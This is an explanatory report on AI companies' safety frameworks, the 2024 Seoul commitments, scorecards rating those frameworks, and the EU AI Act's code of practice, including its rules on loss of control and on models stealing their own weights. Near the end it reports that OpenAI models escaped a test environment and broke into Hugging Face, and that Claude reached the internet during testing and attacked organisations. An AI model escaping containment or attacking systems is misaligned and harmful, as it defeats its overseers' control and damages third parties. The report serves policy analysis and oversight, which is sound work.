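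Even the optimistic estimate, a 1 percent chance of killing everybody, is equivalent on average to 83 million deaths. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (2023) argued that nobody should call scaling "responsible" if they could not rule out a 1 percent risk of extinction, and he thought Anthropic could not rule it out at ASL-3. He proposed calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead. Christiano had much the same doubt about the name, and conceded that people could reasonably object to private companies imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction.

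Campos, who works on risk management for AI, also compared the policies with ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, and found basic parts missing. In particular, the companies had not said how likely a disaster had to be before they would stop. Nuclear engineers routinely set such limits. American regulators, for example, aim for reactors that would suffer serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Anthropic's threshold was a "substantial" increase in risk, and it's unclear whether the 12-point rise in the biology trial would count.

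A defender could answer that any number would be a guess, because to turn the trial's result into a yearly risk, the company would have to estimate how many groups want to cause a pandemic and how often they fail for other reasons. Suppose ten groups try each year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, for a total risk of about 1 percent. A model that doubled each group's chances would add about one percentage point. If there were 100 such groups instead, it would add about nine.

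Campos still has the stronger argument. A company that decides a 12-point rise is not "substantial" has made the same guess without writing it down. A published figure, even one that might be wrong by a factor of ten, would at least let outsiders see how much risk the company was taking on their behalf.

### The developer as judge

Each company wrote its own thresholds, ran or commissioned its own tests and decided what the results meant. Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to keep the company to its public mission. Anthropic also required a senior employee to report to the board and the trust every quarter. Christiano thought this would make decisions deliberate, but he would have preferred effective independent oversight. OpenAI promised outside audits of its evaluations at intervals that its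 own advisory group would choose.

The frameworks are hardest to apply when a test indicates that a model may be dangerous. Early-stage tests ought to be too sensitive, so it is often sensible to respond with a better test, but a company that simply wanted to release its product would do the same. METR (2024) warned that developers might face "intense pressures" to design the new tests to give the result they wanted. Under Anthropic's policy, a pause could end because the company had built the safeguards or because it had rewritten the test, and outsiders would find it difficult to judge whether the rewriting was honest.

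The exceptions for reckless rivals raise a similar problem. METR suggested that a company might keep scaling if competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. METR's reasoning was sound, because a pause by careful companies alone would let careless ones win, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. But every company in a race can regard its rivals as the careless ones. METR's version would at least force the company to make an embarrassing admission to its staff, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. Anthropic set a higher bar, limiting its exception to extreme emergencies, but did not promise to say that its own models had become unsafe.

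### A prototype for law or a reason to wait

Hubinger described how voluntary policies could lead to binding ones. Companies would publish policies with gaps where nobody yet knew how to prove a model safe. Governments would see that most companies had accepted the principle and make it compulsory for all. Researchers would learn to interpret models' inner workings, and governments would fill the gaps with tests based on that knowledge. He argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies follow a standard and the rest don't. METR added that regulators would be able to hire people who had run such tests, and it expected outsiders to demand stricter standards than the companies had chosen.

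Christiano's support depended on this argument. He thought voluntary policies could not replace regulation, because some developers would not adopt them and the public should want more safety than companies would offer. He would have had "significant reservations" about the policies if he had believed they would make regulation harder. He also said he was not a policy expert.

Campos expected the opposite, because he thought the policies let companies promise much and deliver little while giving politicians a rosy picture of the danger. A minister who hears that the leading companies are scaling "responsibly" may reasonably conclude that the matter can wait. A commenter on Christiano's post called the approach regulatory capture, because the companies would be lobbying governments to adopt a system they had designed themselves.

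Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, objected to both the policies and the politics around them. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an essay of October 2023, he and Gabriel Alfour criticised people who thought AI development should stop but publicly asked only for what seemed feasible. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding this view misled others and made a halt seem more extreme than it was.

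The charge was partly justified. Karnofsky would have paused AI development worldwide if he could. A commenter on Christiano's post, who had helped draft Anthropic's test methods, wrote that she would not be scaling up current systems if she ran the world. She put the chance that better tools and training could overcome the main limits of existing models at perhaps 1 in 1,000. These people stated their views openly, but mostly on specialist forums, and METR's original explanation did not mention those views. After readers complained, METR added on 26 October that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, and linked to its leaders' views on pausing.

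Another participant replied that scientists lose influence if they must endorse the most extreme solution to a problem, as climate scientists would if they all had to call for an end to capitalism. But the critics were asking for less, since a researcher can tell a minister that a global pause would be safest and then recommend something more achievable.

Personal interests also complicated the debate, because some of the most prominent people assuring governments that company policies would help regulation had close ties to the companies. Hubinger worked for Anthropic. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both disclosed these ties, and the ties do not make their arguments wrong.

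### What would count as evidence

Hubinger and Christiano's case would look stronger if companies built safeguards they would otherwise have skipped or delayed a model because of a test, or if governments wrote the companies' thresholds into law. Campos and Leahy would have more support if companies loosened their promises as soon as these became burdensome, or if governments cited the policies as a reason not to legislate.

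An early sign that the critics were right came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that the EU AI Act should rely on codes of conduct for the most general models instead of binding duties with penalties. However, the three governments were mainly concerned about European start-ups, so the American companies' policies may have had little influence on the proposal. The final law did include binding duties.

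By February 2026, a single document contained evidence for both sides. Anthropic (2026) reported that its policy had pushed it to build filters against chemical and biological weapons, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such frameworks. Anthropic has an interest in giving this account, but the frameworks and laws do exist.

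Anthropic also reported that its tests had not settled how dangerous its models were. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But even a large laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study ended. This counts against Christiano's expectation that clear warnings would arrive in time to justify a halt. Anthropic added safeguards while in doubt, as its policy intended, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for requiring other companies to do the same. In the same announcement, it replaced some firm commitments with public goals.

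Hubinger's plan for reaching regulation has been only partly realized. In an early 2025 review of his post, a commenter wrote that voluntary policies were unlikely to make any company pause on its own, and that the political climate made durable American regulation doubtful. Hubinger replied that government action had been part of his plan from the beginning. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but does not require those frameworks to include a pause.

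## The Seoul commitments and the spread of company frameworks, May 2024 to 2025

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its safety framework, sixteen companies promised the governments of Britain and South Korea, joint hosts of an AI summit in Seoul, that they would each publish one. They included companies from the United States, China, South Korea, Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates.

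### What the companies promised

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company had to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them;
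- describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold;
- explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing the risks.

The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This is a conditional pause, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft accepted it before they had frameworks of their own. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own results. It may also change its approach as the science develops if it publishes its reasons.

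Little of this was new. Anthropic and OpenAI had already set thresholds in advance, tied safeguards to them and named conditions for stopping, and the UK government had recommended much the same in its October 2023 guide. The signatories also reaffirmed all eight White House commitments as "current best practices". The main additions were a deadline and some duties to explain and consult, such as taking advice from home governments on thresholds "as appropriate".

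The idea of intolerable risk also goes a little further than the capability thresholds in the early frameworks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a risk threshold directly limits how much more likely a given harm may become. Suppose a model would raise a criminal group's yearly chance of causing a billion dollars in damage from 2 to 4 percent, but monitoring stops the group from using the model nine times out of ten. The increase then falls from 2 percentage points to 0.2. A company that accepts an increase of 0.5 points could release the model, but one that accepts only 0.1 could not. Neither company could judge from a capability threshold alone whether its monitoring was good enough.

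Risk is much harder to measure than capability, so Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The Seoul text allows either kind, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The commitments do not mention extinction or loss of control, or define "severe", so they do not meet this report's test for an extinction motive. Their central mechanism, however, came from people who had that motive. Some of these people saw the commitments as a step towards law. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, thought the pledge would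 help lay the foundation for national rules.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024), 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds, so the only ones in place were still those the companies had set themselves.

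### Who published a framework

Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a small American developer of coding models, published frameworks in the summer of 2024. Most of the others waited until February 2025. Meta published a week before the Paris summit, and Amazon on the summit's opening day. xAI also met the deadline, but only with a draft. It promised to revise the draft within three months but took six to publish the final version.

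Four more companies, Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and Minimax, signed after the Seoul summit, bringing the total to twenty. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks, and that number had not grown by METR's December count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the documents, also covers the other eight signatories. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu had published nothing.

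The count was still twelve in early 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised after February 2026) names the same six companies as having broken their promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

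Some companies also published a framework without keeping the rest of the promise. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR records whether each company has capability thresholds, conditions for halting release and conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. This count is slightly too strict, since a company could satisfy the Seoul text with another kind of threshold, but a framework with no condition for halting development clearly leaves out something the company promised.

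### Which frameworks cover loss of control

The frameworks of Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia as they stood in 2025 show how differently companies interpreted the same pledge.

| | Main risks covered | What triggers a response | METR finds conditions for halting | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Release and development | Not covered until 2026 |
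| xAI | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | Scores on particular benchmarks | Release only | Covered, through tests of honesty and similar traits |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Set levels of ability in each area | Release only | Only indirectly, through automated research |
| Nvidia | Cyberattacks; weapons; manipulation; discrimination on a large scale | No capability thresholds | Development only | Not a separate risk |

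Meta started by describing disasters, such as the fully automated break-in of a well-protected corporate network, then asked whether a model would allow someone to cause them. In its first framework, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and it could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it "uniquely" enabled an attack, meaning that nothing else did. If a rival had already released a model with the same ability, Meta's would not qualify, even though it gave attackers a second source of help.

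The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, but other companies have written one. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent protections reached a dangerous ability first, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Stelling and colleagues point out that one company's lower standards then become the baseline for the rest. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's defence that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. That is a real problem, but a company that relies on this exception no longer promises to keep risk below a certain level, only to avoid adding much to it.

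In 2026 Meta replaced its test with one that asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, even if rivals' models would too. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also covers loss of control, which Meta presented as one of the main changes. In it, Meta promises to publish tests for behaviours such as scheming, report on risks from using models inside the company, and disclose evidence that training has taught a model to obscure its reasoning.

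xAI was unusual in publishing numbers. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This is stricter than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, but it does not stop a persistent user. If a model answers 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a question 20 times will get an answer with a probability of:

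1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

xAI's threshold for loss of control is far weaker. It uses MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model passes if it is dishonest less than half the time, so one that lied in 49 out of 100 tests could be released. Honesty matters for keeping control of a model, but a test of it does not measure whether the model could escape, resist being shut down or sabotage its overseers.

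Amazon has a threshold for models that can fully automate AI research. The company worries mainly that such a model would speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks, and says little about a system acting for itself. Nvidia, which mostly sells chips, scores hazards by likelihood, severity and how easily people would notice them. This method suits a company with many products and counts a model's autonomy as a source of risk, but it does not specify in advance which capability should stop a release.

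Among the other companies, Naver names loss of control as a main risk, Magic has a threshold for models that can fund and copy themselves through cybercrime, and Microsoft has one for advanced autonomy. Google DeepMind added levels for models that might undermine human control, but called them exploratory and set no limit on acceptable risk for them. G42 covers only biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, declines to plan for risks from autonomy and self-replication because it considers research on them still immature. That view of the evidence is defensible, but a company that wants its framework to prepare for risks before they appear cannot wait for mature research on all of them.

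### Chinese pledges and frameworks

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, where its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke about aligning AI with human values. Two more Chinese companies signed the commitments later, but none of the three had published a framework by early 2026. China's government was not among the 27 that promised to develop shared thresholds.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and fund research on frontier safety. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published an article on how these commitments mirror those made at Seoul. The two sets overlap on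 testing and transparency, but the Chinese companies did not promise to set risk thresholds or to stop if a model became too dangerous, so their pledge is closer to the White House commitments of 2023.

The Chinese document most like a Western safety framework came from a research institute. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "red lines", which mark intolerable risks, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. These cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Like the work of Koessler and colleagues, the framework considers what a model can do, who or what might cause the harm, and where the model is in use.

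The laboratory also used the method to test recent models. It placed none of them beyond a red line, but put some reasoning models in the yellow zone for self-replication or strategic deception. The Shanghai framework therefore gives more weight to loss of control than Meta's or Amazon's did in 2025. However, it is a proposal to developers and does not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other company.

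China's government has also written about extreme risk in plainer terms than the governments at Seoul did. A national standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework lists among the long-term dangers an AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. A second version in September 2025 added the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and warned of uncontrolled AI that could threaten human survival. Both versions are guidance rather than law, and neither sets a capability threshold at which a company must stop training a model.

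In China, a research institute and a government committee have written about losing control of AI, but the companies that train the country's leading models have published no thresholds for that risk. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving the matter to regulators, which its reviewers call "complete passivity". The criticism is fair for Z.ai, which promised a framework at Seoul, but less so for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not.

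### Twelve frameworks marked out of 100

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit. Its founder, Siméon Campos, criticised the first frameworks in 2023 and co-wrote the study. They scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides how much risk is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for the decisions.

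For each criterion, a framework could get 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A score of 0 meant that the company did not mention the subject, 50 meant that it described a structured approach with important gaps, and 100 meant that its approach was exemplary. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others reviewed it, and the group published its reasons for all 780 scores.

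The four groups count equally, so Anthropic's overall score is the average of 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent, or 34 percent. OpenAI got 33 percent. G42 came third with 24 percent, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Meta got 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20, Amazon 18, and xAI and Nvidia 16 each. Cohere came last with 8 percent.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Score for adopting every best practice found |
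|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows the highest mark any company received on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt the risk committees and internal audits that banks and nuclear operators use, but mostly have not. In risk analysis, the best practices combined would score only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to do it well for AI.

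The 54 percent may be a little too high, because for 16 of the 65 criteria the highest mark went to a company outside the five with the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). A company far from the frontier can promise strict precautions for models it may never build.

Three weaknesses run through nearly all the frameworks:

- **Unknown risks.** Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk that they had not already listed, and the other three got at most 10 percent.
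- **Acceptable risk.** All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining it. OpenAI states how large a severe harm is, but not what probability of one it would accept.
- **Loss of control.** The median score for measures against it was 6 percent. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. The second weakness matters here because an outsider cannot make that assessment if the threshold is "meaningful uplift" and the company does not explain what counts as meaningful.

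Stelling and colleagues call their standard "aspirational", and the industries it comes from developed their practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. The scores therefore do not mean that the best company is a third of the way to being safe.

### Grades for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies more broadly. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, research, news reports and a survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey.

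One of the index's six categories, existential safety, covers preparation for extinction-level risks. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, and Google DeepMind got a D. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. It was the industry's weakest category, and the reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". No company had scored above a D in the previous edition, The Independent reported in December 2025. The rise to D+ is too small to show much progress, especially since each grade is an average of several experts' opinions.

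The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, though it left the grading to the outside panel. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't trace how a company got its grade. SaferAI's scores are easier to check, but they cover only what companies wrote.

The two methods can give different rankings. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta made firmer promises about modelling threats and monitoring its models after release. The Future of Life Institute, which also considered research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind a C overall and Meta a D+. Alibaba and Z.ai had published no safety frameworks, but the institute still gave each a D− for them, partly because its reviewers gave the companies credit for Chinese regulation.

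### Written promises and actual conduct

Grading a company's safety framework can show whether its promises are specific enough to tell if they have been broken, and whether later versions weaken them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" of certain dangers. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" do such things. Its scores fell as a result, although the new wording does not prove that xAI's practices changed.

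xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's abilities and tests, even though it had committed to publishing test results. Its draft framework had included thresholds for cyberattacks, and Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4 exceeded them. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. xAI scored zero for its security measures because it wrote only that they were "appropriate", while Amazon scored 74 percent after describing its own in nearly three pages. Amazon's security may well be better, but the scores measure only what each company disclosed, as in the earlier check on the White House commitments.

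A detailed promise may not be a good one, even if the company keeps it. The company can set a precise threshold so high that a dangerous model passes, or hire an auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. Careful readers can also disagree about what a document commits a company to. METR finds no condition for halting development in xAI's framework, whereas Stelling and colleagues rank xAI joint first for its policy on halting, with a score of 50 percent, though they find the wording heavily hedged.

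Independent audits could settle some of these questions. G42 has promised one every year. Anthropic has committed to a review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. Outside testers would also need to be free to report what they find, and all twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with such reporting.

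## The European Union makes safety frameworks a legal duty, 2024 to 2026

The European Union was already negotiating a law on AI when Anthropic published the first company framework. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 covered particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and put no specific duties on models that can do many things. The AI Act that came into force on 1 August 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code written under the Act explains how they can do this through a safety framework.

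### How general-purpose models entered the Act

From 2021, the Future of Life Institute lobbied to close this gap. It argued that a law that regulated only the uses of AI would burden the small European firms that build products on large models, and spare the companies able to fix those models. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably strengthened the case more than any lobbying did. A week after the release, the member states' governments agreed to regulate general-purpose systems, but left most of the details for later.

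On 17 April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the Act published a reply to the institute's pause letter. They found parts of the letter alarmist but shared its main concern, and promised rules designed for very powerful AI. In June, Parliament voted for a text that would require developers of such models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

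Companies pushed for lighter rules. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. TIME revealed this a month after Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for AI models. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, also opposed strict rules for models, and in November 2023 their governments joined Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on a compromise that put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the few most capable. Most European start-ups escaped the heavier duties, at least at first.

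The Act does not mention extinction and was written mostly with smaller harms in mind, but some of its language comes from the documents of autumn 2023. Recital 110, which explains the rules on the most capable models, repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" and the G7 code's reference to a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. A recital creates no duty by itself, but experts relied on this one when choosing the risks that every company must examine under the code of practice.

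### Four duties above 10^25 operations

The lighter duties, which cover documentation, copyright and training data, apply to general-purpose models. The Commission defines these as models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, but bears the burden of proof.

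Developers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under Article 55:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

Legislators left the choice of tests and the acceptable level of risk to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers systemic-risk models. The Commission appointed nine independent experts to lead work on this chapter, and several had long been concerned with extreme risks. Among them, Yoshua Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction, and Markus Anderljung had led the 2023 proposal for regulating frontier models.

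In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, the experts said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability, or let developers contest the presumption quickly.

### From framework to release

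Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), a company starts with a framework. It sets measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. For biological weapons, tier 1 might be a model no more useful than a search engine, tier 2 one that gives novices real help, and tier 3 one that helps experts design new pathogens. The company states which safeguards each tier requires and estimates when it will reach the next one. It also picks trigger points, such as an amount of training compute, at which it will run quick tests.

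The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval. The company must review the framework at least once a year and explain every change.

Before release, the company identifies the risks its model poses. Every signatory must consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
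- loss of control;
- large, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies must therefore cover loss of control, which several had left out of their own frameworks. OpenAI later used the Code's definition in its legal compliance document. Companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, which most of their frameworks did not require.

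For each risk, the company writes scenarios, gathers evidence from outside the model, and tests the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art. Some of this testing must be open-ended, to catch abilities that nobody thought to measure. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm. This partly answers Siméon Campos's complaint that companies never said how likely a disaster had to be before they would stop. But the Code accepts estimates in words, such as "unlikely". One company could use that word for a chance of 1 in 5 and another for 1 in 1,000, a 200-fold difference that their risk tables might not show.

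Next, the company decides whether each risk is acceptable, and whether all the risks together are. It must leave a safety margin because its tests might have missed something and users might get around its safeguards. If the model reaches tier 2 and the filters against biological misuse are unreliable, the company may not proceed until it has fixed them and repeated the assessment. However, the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the company must decide this in advance, so that it cannot quietly relax its standard when a release is due.

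The safeguards must hold up against people who try to trick or retrain the model. For security, the company must plan for insiders and for outside attackers about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million. The Code counts AI models among the possible insiders, so the company must also consider a model that tries to steal its own weights. The Code exempts a model from these security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights are free to download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain little. As open models improve, this exemption will cover more older models, including some that are still dangerous.

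The company then writes a model report for the AI Office. In the report, it must justify its decision to proceed, say what would make that justification fail, and include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report at least every six months.

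External evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed as safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. Companies could come to rely on the second exception, since few organisations can do this work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should count as qualified and independent. The AI Office has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work with access similar to an employee's.

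A company must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, that counts as a cybersecurity breach. The company must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

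A company does not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. It normally submits the model report by the day of release, but the AI Office can agree to accept the full report up to 15 business days later if it receives an interim one first.

### Where the Code goes beyond company policies

The structure is similar to that of Anthropic's 2023 policy and the Seoul commitments. The differences are in how much a company has to specify and who gets to see that information.

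| Subject | In company policies | In the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to proceed | OpenAI in 2023 would release a model rated "medium" or below after safeguards, and develop one rated "high" or below | The company may develop, release or use a model only if each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Theft of weights | Anthropic in 2023 promised to make dangerous models hard for criminals and terrorists to steal | The company must name the attackers it plans for, including AI models, and the Code specifies a minimum outside team and budget |
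| Outside testers' findings | None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored promised not to interfere with their reporting | After release, the company may not retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and can usually delay publication by at most 30 business days |

The rule on outside testers is probably the largest advance, because it gives the public a source of evidence the company does not control. After release, testers also get free access to the model's visible reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the company can show the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe.

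At Seoul, the companies agreed to publish their frameworks. The Code requires only a public summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce risks, so the public may see less than before even though the regulator sees much more.

The Code built on company policies and now influences them in turn. A framework template from METR (2025) draws mainly on the Code and only secondarily on those policies.

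### Who signed the Code and who refused

Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. Those that don't sign have to show compliance by other means, and for those that do, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce risks, while the requirement for a written framework comes from the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

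The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Google signed with reservations, warning that the rules could slow Europe down and expose trade secrets. Mistral had never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but the AI Office may receive one under the Code for any model Mistral has above the threshold.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code* quotes the company's view that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

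Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second objection has some merit, because Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, random samples of test results or a 30-day limit on delaying outsiders' findings. But the Act is so general that any useful guide would have to add detail, and Meta still has to meet the same four duties without one. No Chinese developer is listed as a signatory either, although the duties apply to every company that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU.

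### The first months of enforcement

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, getting access to models for testing, ordering a company to reduce a risk, and imposing fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's SB 53 allows for a violation.

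The Commission can also restrict a model or take it off the market. A Commission spokesman raised this possibility on 11 September, when a journalist asked about attacks by OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). An order to withdraw a model is of little use if the weights are already public, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

It has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit, and higher pay to compete with the companies for experts. Extreme-risk researchers do have a voice in the process. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, chairs the scientific panel that advises the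 AI Office (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some leading developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and fine the company for not answering.

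The regulators soon had more urgent matters to ask about. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI attack from "a corporate blog post" (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*).

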